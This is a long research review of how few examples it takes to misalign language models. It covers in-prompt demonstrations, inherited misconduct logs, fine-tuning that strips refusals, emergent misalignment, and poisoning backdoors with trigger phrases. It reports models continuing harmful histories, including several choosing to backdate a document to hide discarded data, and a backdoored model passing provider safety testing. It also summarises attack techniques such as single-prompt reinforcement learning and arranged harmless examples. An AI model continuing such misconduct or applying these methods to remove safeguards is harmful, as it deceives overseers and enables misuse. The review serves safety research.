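Most of the models Liu and colleagues tested did not show the effect. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers after either demonstrations or documents. Grok 4.1 showed gaps of 10.9 points for financial advice and 12.5 for false beliefs. Kimi K2.5 showed a gap of 6.2 points for false beliefs and almost none for financial advice. Open-weight Qwen and Mistral models, some tested with as many as 128 examples, mostly refused or became incoherent, and demonstrations had no consistent advantage over documents.

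The three models with no misaligned answers were sampled only 32 times per condition, which is enough to rule out an effect as large as Gemini's but not a small one. If a model's true rate were 6.2 per cent, like Kimi's, 32 independent answers would include no misaligned ones about one time in eight. The screen also used only demonstrations, and the researchers did not report giving these three models the explicit instruction that strongly affected Gemini and Grok.

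Adding more examples did not increase misalignment. In Gemini, the share of coherent answers that were misaligned was 40.6 per cent after two financial demonstrations, 39.7 per cent after four or eight, and 7.8 per cent after 64, because the model refused more often as the prompt grew. Many-shot jailbreaking shows the opposite trend. The researchers tested only one collection of examples, so the decline could be due to the particular examples added or to the length of the prompt.

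The nearest evidence on the effect of a single demonstration comes from *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, a forum post by Berczi, Kim and colleagues about harmless facts. They filled prompts with questions and answers in which someone describes his birthplace, habits and favourite music, all of which fit Adolf Hitler. After about six such facts, Llama 3.3 70B said it was Hitler half the time when asked who it was. Its average alignment score on five unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100. On a broader set of 38 questions, it fell only from 91 to 74.

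In the same project, a single fact made GPT-4.1 answer as the murderous version of the Terminator about 44 per cent of the time, although the Hitler facts had affected it less than they affected Llama. The number of examples needed therefore depends on the character as well as the model. Some sets of examples never worked. Fine-tuning on outdated bird names produces nineteenth-century behaviour, but even 90 examples in a prompt had practically no such effect. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the facts must point to a character already well represented in the model.

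### Is this just instruction following?

Liu and colleagues accept that ordinary instruction following could explain their results. The model may infer from eight reckless answers in a row that the user wants a reckless adviser, and respond accordingly, without any deeper change in its character.

The examples added little that a description could not supply. When the researchers replaced them with a description of a misaligned character for Gemini to adopt, 68.8 per cent of its answers were misaligned in the financial version and 42.2 per cent in the sports version. When the prompt contained harmful documents and an instruction to continue, the figures on the same questions were 66.4 and 53.9 per cent.

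A stronger instruction could also cancel the effect. The researchers took prompts that told Gemini to continue the harmful pattern, some directly and some by claiming false authority. Without changing the user's message, they added a system message (the developer's instructions to the model) saying that the block of text was untrusted evidence. This reduced misaligned answers from between 40.0 and 56.2 per cent to none in 105 for either attack on either subject. In a separate check, Gemini could still find and use a code that appeared only in the untrusted block, so it wasn't just ignoring the text. The result applies to fixed attacks on one model, and an attacker who could adapt to the system message might do better.

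There is also some evidence from models' outputs and internal activations. A reader who tried to repeat the Hitler experiment saw Llama remark that somebody seemed to be assembling a profile of a person. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen the same thing and that the effect in prompts is "largely role-play". Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones by the model's internal activations. Biographical examples in a prompt made models speak as historical figures with little change in how their activations represented truth. Emergent misalignment from fine-tuning produced a much larger change. The study's prompts did not contain bad advice, though, so its results apply to Liu's experiment only by analogy.

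In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared prompting with fine-tuning more directly, but their results are harder to interpret. They put eight openly evil answers in the prompts of four open-weight models, which then gave harmful answers to ordinary chat questions and scored about 17 out of 100 for evil on average. Models fine-tuned on insecure code averaged about 28. The fine-tuned models behaved worst on questions whose internal representation was close to that of their training data, while the prompted models showed no such pattern. They conclude that fine-tuned misalignment is not a general evil persona. But they seem to have measured closeness to the insecure code in both cases, and the prompted models were never given that code, so there is little reason to expect their behaviour to depend on it. A fairer test would measure closeness to the eight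 answers in the prompt.

Instruction following doesn't fully explain these results. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 follow instructions very well, yet the demonstrations did not affect them. They may have taken the examples to be only about money, or recognised the broader pattern and declined to follow it. Gemini is probably obeying an implied request, but it isn't obvious why it would take eight answers about investments as a request to be callous to lonely people.

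### Continuing misconduct already in the record

A related danger arises when a model takes over a task in which it or another model has already misbehaved. It may read a log of those earlier actions before deciding what to do next. The usual harm is that the model continues the same misconduct, which is a separate problem from bad examples spoiling answers on unrelated subjects.

In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) tested 17 models on 100 short scenarios. Each scenario listed three harmful actions already taken and offered four possible next steps, two safe and two unsafe. In one, a student has bought a leaked exam paper and used it to revise, and must decide whether to confess or keep going. Each model faced every scenario twice, once with a neutral system prompt and once with an added sentence requiring it to stay consistent with the strategy so far. The table shows the percentage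 of unsafe choices for some of the models.

| Model | Neutral prompt | With the consistency instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 98 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 91 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 4 | 7 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76 | 100 |

The first column agrees with Liu's negative results, since GPT-5.5 and the Claude models can read a record of misconduct without continuing it. The second column shows how much that depends on the rest of the prompt. When all three earlier actions were safe, the same instruction led to unsafe choices at most 8 per cent of the time in any model, so the effect again depends on combining the instruction with unsafe earlier actions. The smallest models in the Claude and GPT families were the least affected, perhaps because they are worse at picking up a pattern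 from a short history.

With an explicit instruction to be consistent in place, one harmful action after two safe ones raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of unsafe actions from 4 to 100 per cent. Sonnet 4.6 chose an unsafe action 44 per cent of the time after one harmful action and 98 per cent after two. GPT-5.5 stayed at or below 3 per cent after one and reached 76 per cent after two.

Some models did more than continue the earlier behaviour. In one scenario, a thesis student had been quietly discarding inconvenient survey responses, and the adviser asked for the raw data. Under the consistency instruction, nine models, including Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, chose to backdate a document to make the exclusions look planned.

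These percentages are less exact than they look. Rodríguez Salgado wrote the scenarios and the harm ratings alone, called each model once per scenario, and turned reasoning off where the provider allowed it. Opus 4.7 scored 91 per cent in the main test but about 70 per cent in the experiment that varied the number of harmful actions, although the two conditions appear to be the same. Relabelling the options lowered Gemini's rate under the neutral prompt from 76 to 47 per cent, although its rate with the instruction stayed at 100 per cent. The models also only picked an action from a list and did not have to carry it out.

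Longer simulations show a weaker version of the same tendency without any demand for consistency. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested models running a simulated investment fund whose stated goal was profit, while messages urged them to favour low emissions. Newer models kept to the goal for 30 steps when they ran the fund from the beginning. When they took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had drifted away from the goal, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually continued the drift. GPT-5.1 was the only model that recovered consistently across the trading tests. However, the models inherited the portfolio as well as the log, and some bought the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones, so part of what looks like imitation may be a failure to sell inherited stocks.

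Another weakness of these tests is that a model may recognise that it didn't write the history. If it behaves better for that reason, the test will overstate how well it would behave after its own misconduct. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, gave models histories of serious misconduct and then asked whether they had written the earlier turns. Claude Opus 4.5 denied it in 88 per cent of cases. This figure has no proper control, because the researchers had no genuine examples of Opus 4.5 behaving that badly, and a model might deny writing such a history even if it had written it. In a separate test, models asked only to continue ordinary conversations with replaced turns almost never mentioned the change.

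### Replayed logs and stored memories

Many products feed a model records of earlier work, and these experiments suggest that the form of the record can matter as much as its contents. Past conversations turned into sample dialogues resemble Liu's demonstrations, while the same text stored as notes to consult is closer to the documents. Gemini's results in those two conditions differed by about 30 points. Merging tool results into the assistant's turns would also remove the distinction that protected Grok. This is an inference from simpler prompts, since none of these studies tested a commercial memory feature.

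Storing text as documents offers little protection if another part of the prompt tells the model to follow them. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini the same search results, from a collection in which half the documents were harmful, under two sets of instructions. When the instructions presented the results as evidence, 1.0 per cent of answers about finance and 2.6 per cent about sports were unsafe. When they told the model to follow the behaviour in the documents, the rates were 18.8 and 54.5 per cent. Even with the instruction to follow them, the financial documents had little effect on the broad test questions. Of the coherent answers, 4.5 per cent were misaligned, which was not a statistically significant difference from the evidence version. With the sports documents, 11 of 22 coherent answers were misaligned, a much higher rate but from a very small sample.

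A developer could easily write such an instruction with good intentions, for instance to stop an assistant from changing its approach halfway through a long task. The instruction would do no harm while the log was clean, but after one bad action by an earlier model, or one forged entry, it could lead the assistant to continue the misconduct.

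## How few training examples does it take to remove refusals?

One example can be enough, at least in small open-weight models. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers removed most refusals from 15 such models by training each on a single harmful request, with no sample answer. In 2023, another group needed ten harmful examples to do much the same to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The number fell partly because the training method changed, and the newer method uses a good deal of information besides the request.

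Harmless training data can also weaken refusals, though the effect is usually smaller and usually takes hundreds or thousands of examples. This matters to more people, because most people who fine-tune a model are not trying to remove its refusals.

### From hundreds of examples to ten

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes two early attacks. One removed GPT-4's refusals with 340 examples, and the other, called shadow alignment, used 100. Qi, Zeng and colleagues needed only ten in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on harmful requests paired with harmful answers, then tested the models on 330 other requests that the developers' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of answers that received a 5, the most harmful score.

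| Harmful examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 88.8 | 50.0 |
| 50 | 87.0 | 80.3 |
| 100 | 91.8 | 80.0 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo refused few harmful requests after training on ten examples, while Llama 2's refusals kept falling up to about fifty. Training on ten examples cost less than 20 cents on OpenAI's fine-tuning service and took only five weight updates on Llama 2. None of the test requests appeared in the training data, so the models had learned to comply with harmful requests in general.

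Another set of ten examples contained nothing harmful but trained the models to put obedience first. It raised Llama 2's rate from zero to as much as 72.1 per cent. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from zero to 7.3 per cent after three passes through the data, 49.1 per cent after five and 87.3 per cent after ten. With 100 openly harmful examples, the number of passes hardly mattered.

Qi's group thought that the obedience examples worked by giving the model a new identity. Xie, Song and Luo (2025) found a problem with this explanation in *Attack via Overfitting*. Shuffling the ten examples cut the success rate against Llama 2 from 78 to as little as 8 per cent, although the examples still described the same obedient character. They then reached an average success rate of 95 per cent on ten models, including GPT-4.1, with ten harmless question-and-answer pairs arranged in a particular way. Without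 the arrangement, the rate for Llama 2 dropped from 93 to 4 per cent, so ten ordinary harmless examples are not enough by themselves, at least for that model.

Small amounts of harmful data also weaken refusals in newer models, though the effect varies by model. In *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026), the training set had 5,000 examples, of which 100 (2 per cent) were harmful. On StrongREJECT, a public set of about 300 harmful requests, the refusal rate fell from 99.4 to 24.6 per cent in Qwen3-4B and from 98.4 to 24.9 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 80.5 to 50.8 per cent in Qwen2.5-14B. Three reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, refused only 39 to 81 per cent of the requests before this training and 22 to 35 per cent after it.

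Halloran also removed refusals from the same six models by editing their weights directly, without training. This lowered the refusal rate more than fine-tuning did in three of the models and less in the other three.

### Fewer than ten

The lowest counts for ordinary supervised training come from test-time training, which updates a model's weights for one request and then discards the changes. Developers use it to improve performance on difficult problems. In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) let an attacker supply a few harmful examples for the update. They report that one example substantially weakened safety in most of their set-ups.

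Most of their published figures are for five training examples. They posed 50 harmful requests ten times each and counted a request as a success if any of the ten answers was harmful. The success rate rose from 4 to 94 per cent in Llama 3 70B and from 2 to 78 per cent in Qwen3-32B.

Larger models took more updates to change. After a single update, two of the smallest models gave at least one harmful answer to 96 per cent of the requests, compared with 10 per cent for Llama 3 70B and none for Qwen3-32B. But the researchers chose the training settings on smaller models and adapted them for the two large ones, so better settings might narrow the gap.

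These rates are high partly because each request was tried more than once. In one test on the larger GPT-OSS-120B, 86 per cent of requests produced at least one harmful answer, but only 26 per cent of all answers were harmful. More training raised these figures to 100 and 81 per cent, so the attack then hardly depended on repeated attempts.

Heavy training on a few examples can also break a model, and automated judges can mistake its broken outputs for harmful answers. Antonelli and colleagues gave a standard judge model 50 broken outputs, such as gibberish or repetitions of the request, and it marked all 50 as harmful. The researchers therefore added a check for broken text and counted only answers that passed it.

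### One prompt and no answer

Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GRP-Obliteration*, reduced the training data from a handful of examples to a single prompt with no answer attached. The prompt was a relatively mild request for false news, with no mention of violence or other crimes. They trained each of 15 open-weight models on it separately. The models had between 7 and 20 billion parameters and came from six families, including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-OSS.

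Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its own answers, so it doesn't require an example answer to copy, as supervised fine-tuning does. Here the model wrote several answers to the request, and another model gave the highest scores to those that carried it out. Developers commonly use the same algorithm to make models more helpful and better behaved.

The next table gives attack success rates in per cent on five public test sets. It compares training on the one prompt with training on a larger set of harmful requests from AdvBench ("full data"). The last three columns are averages over the 15 models.

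| Test set | GPT-OSS-20B before | One prompt | Full data | Average before | One prompt | Full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry-Bench | 13 | 93 | 91 | 43 | 92 | 93 |
| AdvBench | 0 | 94 | 86 | 12 | 89 | 90 |
| HarmBench | 0 | 96 | 87 | 25 | 90 | 91 |
| JailbreakBench | 0 | 91 | 77 | 17 | 86 | 86 |
| StrongREJECT | 0 | 46 | 61 | 14 | 59 | 64 |

On average, training on one prompt removed refusals almost as effectively as training on the full set. Russinovich and colleagues measure this with a combined score, which multiplies the attack success rate by the share of its ordinary ability that a model keeps. The score averaged 79 per cent for one prompt and 81 per cent for the full set. It averaged 69 per cent for models whose refusals other people had removed by editing the weights.

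The averages include some models that rarely refused in the first place. A small reasoning model from DeepSeek, for example, complied with 78 per cent of the Sorry-Bench requests before the training. GPT-OSS-20B is a clearer case because it began with strong refusals. Sorry-Bench sorts its requests into narrow categories, from malware to bad legal advice, and the original model refused every request in 25 of the 44 categories shown in the paper. After training on the request for false news, it complied with at least 60 per cent of the requests in every one of them.

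StrongREJECT gives much lower figures than the other tests, probably because of how it judges answers. Its evaluator scores each answer between 0 and 1, so it can distinguish a useful answer from a poor one. AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench all relied on a general safety classifier, which seems to mark even nonsense as harmful. One Ministral model with edited weights had lost nearly all its ability, solving only 1.7 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems. The classifier still marked about 90 per cent of its AdvBench answers as harmful, while it scored 0.8 per cent on StrongREJECT and zero on Sorry-Bench. GPT-OSS-20B kept most of its ability after the one-prompt training, so nonsense answers can't explain its results. But its StrongREJECT figure of 46 per cent is probably a better guide than 94 per cent to how often it would give real help to someone intending harm.

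### What "one prompt" leaves out

The request supplied little of the information in this experiment. The model wrote the harmful answers, having learned how to do so in pretraining. The judge then scored them using the researchers' detailed instructions about what counts as carrying out a request. Each score added information that the request did not contain, and training used the same request repeatedly with new answers. Russinovich and colleagues also tuned the training for each family of models.

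The training that improved a small model's mathematics with the sail problem was similar, using that one problem and more than a million sampled answers. The method that undoes a model's safety training with "one prompt" also uses a judge that rewards harmful answers, which a line left in a data file by accident would not supply.

Antonelli's group ran something close to a control for this, training each model briefly on the harmful request alone, with no answer and no judge. Averaged over their models, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer in ten rose only from 4 to 17 per cent, and the two largest models hardly changed. The comparison isn't exact, because this training was much shorter and each model was tested on the same request it had just trained on. Still, the result suggests that an unlabelled prompt has little influence without scores.

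Results from an image generator also suggest that the training mostly releases abilities the model already has. Russinovich and colleagues used 200 requests for sexual images to train a version of Stable Diffusion that had been made safer. The rate of harmful sexual images rose from 56 to nearly 90 per cent, and training on ten requests had a similar effect. The effect on violent and disturbing images was much smaller. The researchers suggest that a language model only has to stop refusing, whereas an image model may first have to learn to draw what is requested.

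Researchers have shown the one-prompt result only in fairly small models whose weights they could retrain. Other abilities declined only slightly on average, but some models lost much more. Qwen3-14B's score on school mathematics fell from 92 to 71 per cent, and one DeepSeek model's score for following instructions fell from 59 to 25 per cent. In its account of the work, Microsoft says it is not arguing that current alignment methods are ineffective, since they reduce harmful output in many real products. It advises teams to test safety as well as ability whenever they adapt a model.

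### Harmless data

Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that a model could lose some of its refusals without any harmful data or tricks. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of requests and helpful answers. After one pass through Alpaca, the rate of highly harmful answers rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama 2. Dolly had a somewhat smaller effect on both. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst-affected subjects.

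The most thorough recent evidence comes from Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They produced 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They trained each version on 1,600 examples from one of five harmless datasets and repeated every combination with three random seeds. When tested on 288 harmful requests, 84 of the versions had compliance rates at least 10 percentage points higher than their original models.

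The type of training data made a large difference. The comparison covers 105 versions of the seven main models, each made by training only a small adapter. All 21 versions trained on Alpaca crossed the 10-point line, as did 18 of the 21 trained on Dolly and 15 of the 21 trained on a collection of coding instructions. Compliance rose by a median of 22, 22 and 15 points respectively. No version trained on medical exam questions crossed the line. Among those trained on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, only versions of OLMo-2-13B did, with compliance rising by 23 to 35 points.

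Compliance also depended on the training method. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7 per cent of the harmful requests before fine-tuning, with 34 to 59 per cent after adapter training on the instruction datasets, and with 54 to 84 per cent after training all its weights. Across three runs that differed only in their random seed, compliance typically varied by 5 percentage points and sometimes by as much as 26, so a developer who tests one run can't assume that the next will be equally safe.

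In runs that ended with weaker refusals, compliance typically rose by 22 points, and 9 of those came in the first eighth of training, or about 200 examples. The models could still recognise harmful requests, since probes of their internal activations separated these from harmless ones almost perfectly.

Studies disagree about whether training on mathematics weakens safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on GSM8K substantially weakened it in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, but in Cao's experiments the same dataset left Llama-3.1-8B's refusals intact. Different training settings may explain this, since Qi and colleagues found that larger and less stable updates generally did more damage even when the harmless training data stayed the same.

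Training a model to reason can weaken its refusals much more than training it on short solutions. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) compared open-weight reasoning models with the models they were built from. On StrongREJECT, attack success rates were below 5 per cent for the original models and 60 to 95 per cent for the reasoning models. One reasoning model, s1.1, was trained on only 1,000 examples of reasoning about science and puzzles.

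These models often complied after generating an excuse for doing so. Asked for a way to steal customers' card details, one wrote that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences. Yong and Bach searched s1.1's training data for phrases common in such excuses and found none, so the model had not simply copied the habit. Their success rates may be too high, because they set the threshold for harm at 2 on a scale from 1 (completely safe) to 5. The damage was preventable, since a version of s1.1 trained with 50 added safety examples refused more than 95 per cent of harmful requests. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports repairing fine-tuned models with a single safety example.

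### Which harmless examples do the damage?

Whether fine-tuning on harmless examples weakens refusals depends on which examples are used. *DataShield* (2026) ranks harmless samples by their predicted effect on safety and trains models on either the 1,000 riskiest or the 1,000 least risky. The riskiest samples badly weakened refusals, while the least risky left the models safer than before fine-tuning.

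Researchers don't agree on what makes a harmless sample risky. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) attributes the risk to outliers and finds that only 100 of them are enough to undermine safety. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests almost the opposite, since 100 list-style samples that closely resembled one another did about 16 per cent more damage than 100 samples chosen because they resembled harmful data. Harmless data may weaken refusals in several ways. Finding these samples meant searching through a collection of thousands.

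Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, suggest that the effect of a training example depends mainly on how the model would have responded to it before training. Training a model to answer a harmless request it would have refused teaches it to replace refusal with compliance, and it may then do the same with harmful requests. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with two training sets that had the same harmless answers. The model initially refused 91 per cent of the requests in the first set and 94 per cent in the second. After training, the attack success rates were 69 per cent for the first set and 5 per cent for the second.

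Only the second set contained a superficial pattern, which the model could learn to ignore without changing its other refusals. The first set offered no such shortcut, and the model became less inclined to refuse in general. Wang and Hu's group ran each condition only once and counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a success, so the exact rates are uncertain, but a gap of 64 points is hard to attribute to chance. The result is also awkward for developers who fine-tune a model to stop it refusing harmless requests, because their training data will consist largely of requests that the model used to refuse.

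### Customers and holders of the weights

A customer of a hosted fine-tuning service has much less freedom than someone who has the weights. When Qi and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only training setting they controlled was the number of passes through their data.

OpenAI could also screen the training data, but in 2023 its service accepted all 100 of the openly harmful examples. Its separate moderation tool flagged only 17 per cent of the requests and 21 per cent of the answers. GPT-4, used as a judge, classified all 100 as harmful, so better screening was already possible. But GPT-4 flagged none of the ten obedience examples, and a filter that looks for harmful content cannot be expected to catch data that has none. With ten harmless pairs, Xie and colleagues reached a 96 per cent success rate against GPT-4.1 through the hosted service.

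Testing the finished model is a better safeguard, but an attacker can plan for it. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave highly harmful answers to 4.2 per cent of harmful requests, close to the original model's rate. When the requests included a secret trigger phrase, the rate was 63.3 per cent. A provider that didn't know the phrase could easily have judged the model safe.

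Some services give customers more control over training. The GPT-OSS-120B results came from Tinker, a commercial service that lets users set many of the training options, and the attack cost less than two dollars. The one-prompt method requires even more control because the attacker must supply the scoring as well as the data, so it cannot be run on a service that accepts only finished examples.

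An attacker who has the weights faces none of these obstacles. He can use any data and any scoring, try again as often as he likes, or skip the training and edit the weights directly. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a set of tools for measuring what open-weight models can do without their safeguards, includes 51 harmful training requests for simulating this kind of attacker. Needing one example instead of a hundred saves him little effort, since a hundred harmful examples are not hard to find. Low counts matter more on hosted services, where each additional harmful example gives the provider another chance to notice.

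## How many training examples does emergent misalignment take?

Emergent misalignment usually takes thousands of training examples. The experiment that made the effect known used 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the main follow-up studies used about as many. Reckless medical advice works faster, with the first signs appearing after a few hundred examples. There is no good evidence that fine-tuning on one example or a handful is enough. Researchers have produced a similar effect from a single example, but they did it by fitting a steering vector (a direction added to a model's internal activations) instead of fine-tuning.

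Ten training examples can be enough to remove a model's refusals, which is much easier than causing emergent misalignment. Attacks on refusals are therefore a poor guide to how many examples emergent misalignment takes.

### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, with answers containing security flaws that the assistant did not mention. The researchers deleted all comments from the code and checked the variable names so that nothing in the text would point to security. According to the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with their article, "payload" appeared five times in the dataset, in function calls, and "kill" and "exploit" never appeared.

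Models in two control groups did not become broadly misaligned. One group was trained on secure code, and the other on the same insecure code but with users who had asked for it for a harmless reason, such as a computer security class. Insecure code is therefore not enough by itself to cause the effect, and the researchers concluded that the model learns the malice implied by giving such code to someone who doesn't expect it. One referee suggested instead that the harmless wording of the requests is a strong cue that overrides the effect. The result with harmless requests is consistent with both explanations.

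Even after training on 6,000 examples, only a minority of answers were misaligned. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions the researchers chose because they brought out interesting behaviour, and 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment and found a rate of 7.5 per cent on the original eight questions, compared with 0.2 per cent after training on secure code. Newer models can be more susceptible. Betley's group cites a test by Chua and colleagues in which GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 48 per cent of the time after training on insecure code.

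The next table gives more of Schreiber and Goldstein's results for GPT-4o. All the scores are percentages, and higher is better.

| Test | After insecure code | After secure code | Before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty on a deception test | 26.9 | 50.0 | 51.4 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 63.5 | 83.0 | 75.5 |
| General alignment | 77.0 | 90.4 | 91.8 |
| Refusal of harmful requests (StrongREJECT) | 98.1 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

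Betley and colleagues also trained models on 500, 2,000 or all 6,000 distinct examples, repeating the smaller sets so that every model received the same number of updates. The models trained on fewer distinct examples were less misaligned. They also told the referees that further passes through the full dataset did not increase the effect. Repeating examples therefore did not make up for having fewer distinct ones, unlike in the mathematics experiment with the sail problem.

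### How much of the data has to be bad?

In these experiments, all the training examples were bad. A *Nature* referee pointed out that a real developer is more likely to have a mostly sound dataset with a small unsafe part, and that Betley and colleagues had not tested this.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For every question, it wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the wrong answers in any one subject made it broadly misaligned. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones, so looking only for outrageous answers could miss dangerous data.

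The researchers then mixed good and bad answers while keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health answers (1,500) were subtly wrong, or when 75 per cent of the code examples (4,500) were insecure. At 5 per cent, or 300 bad examples, the misalignment score was still zero for both subjects, although an internal feature associated with toxic characters had already become more active.

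Wang and colleagues warn that these shares of bad data are not a lower bound, because other studies have changed models' behaviour with much smaller ones. Wang and colleagues also used a fairly strict test, which counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. A looser test might have detected a change at a lower share.

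Because the total number of examples never changed, the share of bad answers and their number rose together, so we can't tell from this experiment which one matters. If it is the share, a developer can add good answers to 1,500 wrong ones until they do no harm, but this won't help if it is the number.

### Count against share

The number of examples matters much more for backdoors, which are behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the training data. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack succeeded if the trained model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text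 otherwise.

The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. Larger models train on more text, so 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's, but this twentyfold difference had little effect on the result.

Souly and colleagues found a similar result in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. The backdoor's success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the ordinary data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. If emergent misalignment works the same way, 1,500 wrong health answers would be as harmful in a dataset of a million examples as in one of 6,000. But a backdoor is a narrow behaviour with a fixed trigger, and the researchers leave open whether more complex behaviour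 requires more examples.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found cases in which clean data made bad data more effective. Its main experiment used a harmless trait. The researchers told the small model Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, and a fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of them never answered in German. But a copy fine-tuned on those 5,000 lists plus 100,000 that the ordinary model had written for other users answered Michael in German 72 per cent of the time, and still answered everyone else in English.

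There was still a minimum number of poisoned examples. The table shows the results with 100,000 clean lists in every training set.

| Poisoned lists | German answers to Michael at the end of training |
|---|---|
| 400 | 0% |
| 500 | 18% |
| 650 | 33% |
| 1,500 | 70% |
| 5,000 | 72% |

The minimum depended on the model and on the batch size, which is the number of examples processed before each update. It was higher for Gemma-3-4b, another small model. In a training set of 30,000, 750 poisoned lists had no effect on it, but with 1,500 it began to answer in German. With batches of 64 or fewer examples, 500 poisoned lists had no effect on Qwen3-8B.

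Clarke and colleagues explain the result with a simple statistical model. When every training example includes both the number task and the name Michael, the model can't tell which of them goes with the trait. Clean examples have the task without the name, so they show that the name is what matters. The formula is:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c))

L is the fraction of the trait that appears when the trigger is present, n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c is the number of clean ones. q ranges from 0, when the clean examples are unrelated to the poisoned ones, to 1, when they match except for the trigger and the trait. The constants a and c represent the influence of the original model. Because a is much smaller than c, this influence favours linking the trait to the task.

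With the researchers' illustrative values (a = 50 and c = 1,500), the formula gives L = 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 0.76, near the 72 per cent they observed. For 400 poisoned examples with the same clean data, the formula gives 0.21, but the experiment produced no German. The formula therefore accounts for clean data strengthening the effect, but not for such a sharp threshold.

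The same study includes one experiment on misalignment, with 970 training examples in every set. The bad examples were answers that gamed the test for a task, paired with a system prompt that made passing the grading script the only goal. The clean examples were Qwen3-8B's own answers under an ordinary system prompt. Under the grading-script prompt, 4.3 per cent of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned before training. The rate rose to 6.7 per cent when all 970 training examples were bad, and to 15.7 per cent when only a fifth of them, about 194, were bad.

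That damage appeared only with the special prompt or a similar one. Under the ordinary prompt, the model behaved about as well as before. The rates are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers reported each run at the point in training where misalignment was highest.

These results may be compatible with the finding that clean data hardly matters, although they seem to conflict with it. Souly's fine-tuning sets paired every harmful request that had the trigger with another that lacked it and was followed by a refusal. The sets therefore always contained the contrast that Clarke's models needed, however much other data surrounded it. Souly's poisoned answers also displayed the unwanted behaviour openly, while a list of numbers gives a model very little to learn from.

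Clean data can also weaken a trait. Clarke and colleagues cite a study in which replacing a quarter of the data with examples from an unbiased source nearly stopped the transfer of a hidden preference. They also cite an experiment by Betley's group in which 90 examples were enough to give a model the persona of Adolf Hitler. Adding 3,000 ordinary examples confined the persona to prompts with a trigger. Ninety examples, far fewer than 6,000, may have been enough because they all described one well-known person.

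The claim of a threshold at about 250 examples deserves less weight. In *Subliminal Corruption* (Vir and Bhatnagar, 2025), GPT-2 became strongly sycophantic (it agreed with users' false statements) after training on 250 lists of numbers written by a sycophantic copy of itself. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards. The researchers also measured sycophancy by how similar the model's answers were to reference texts, which is a crude method. Moreover, sycophancy is very different from broad malice.

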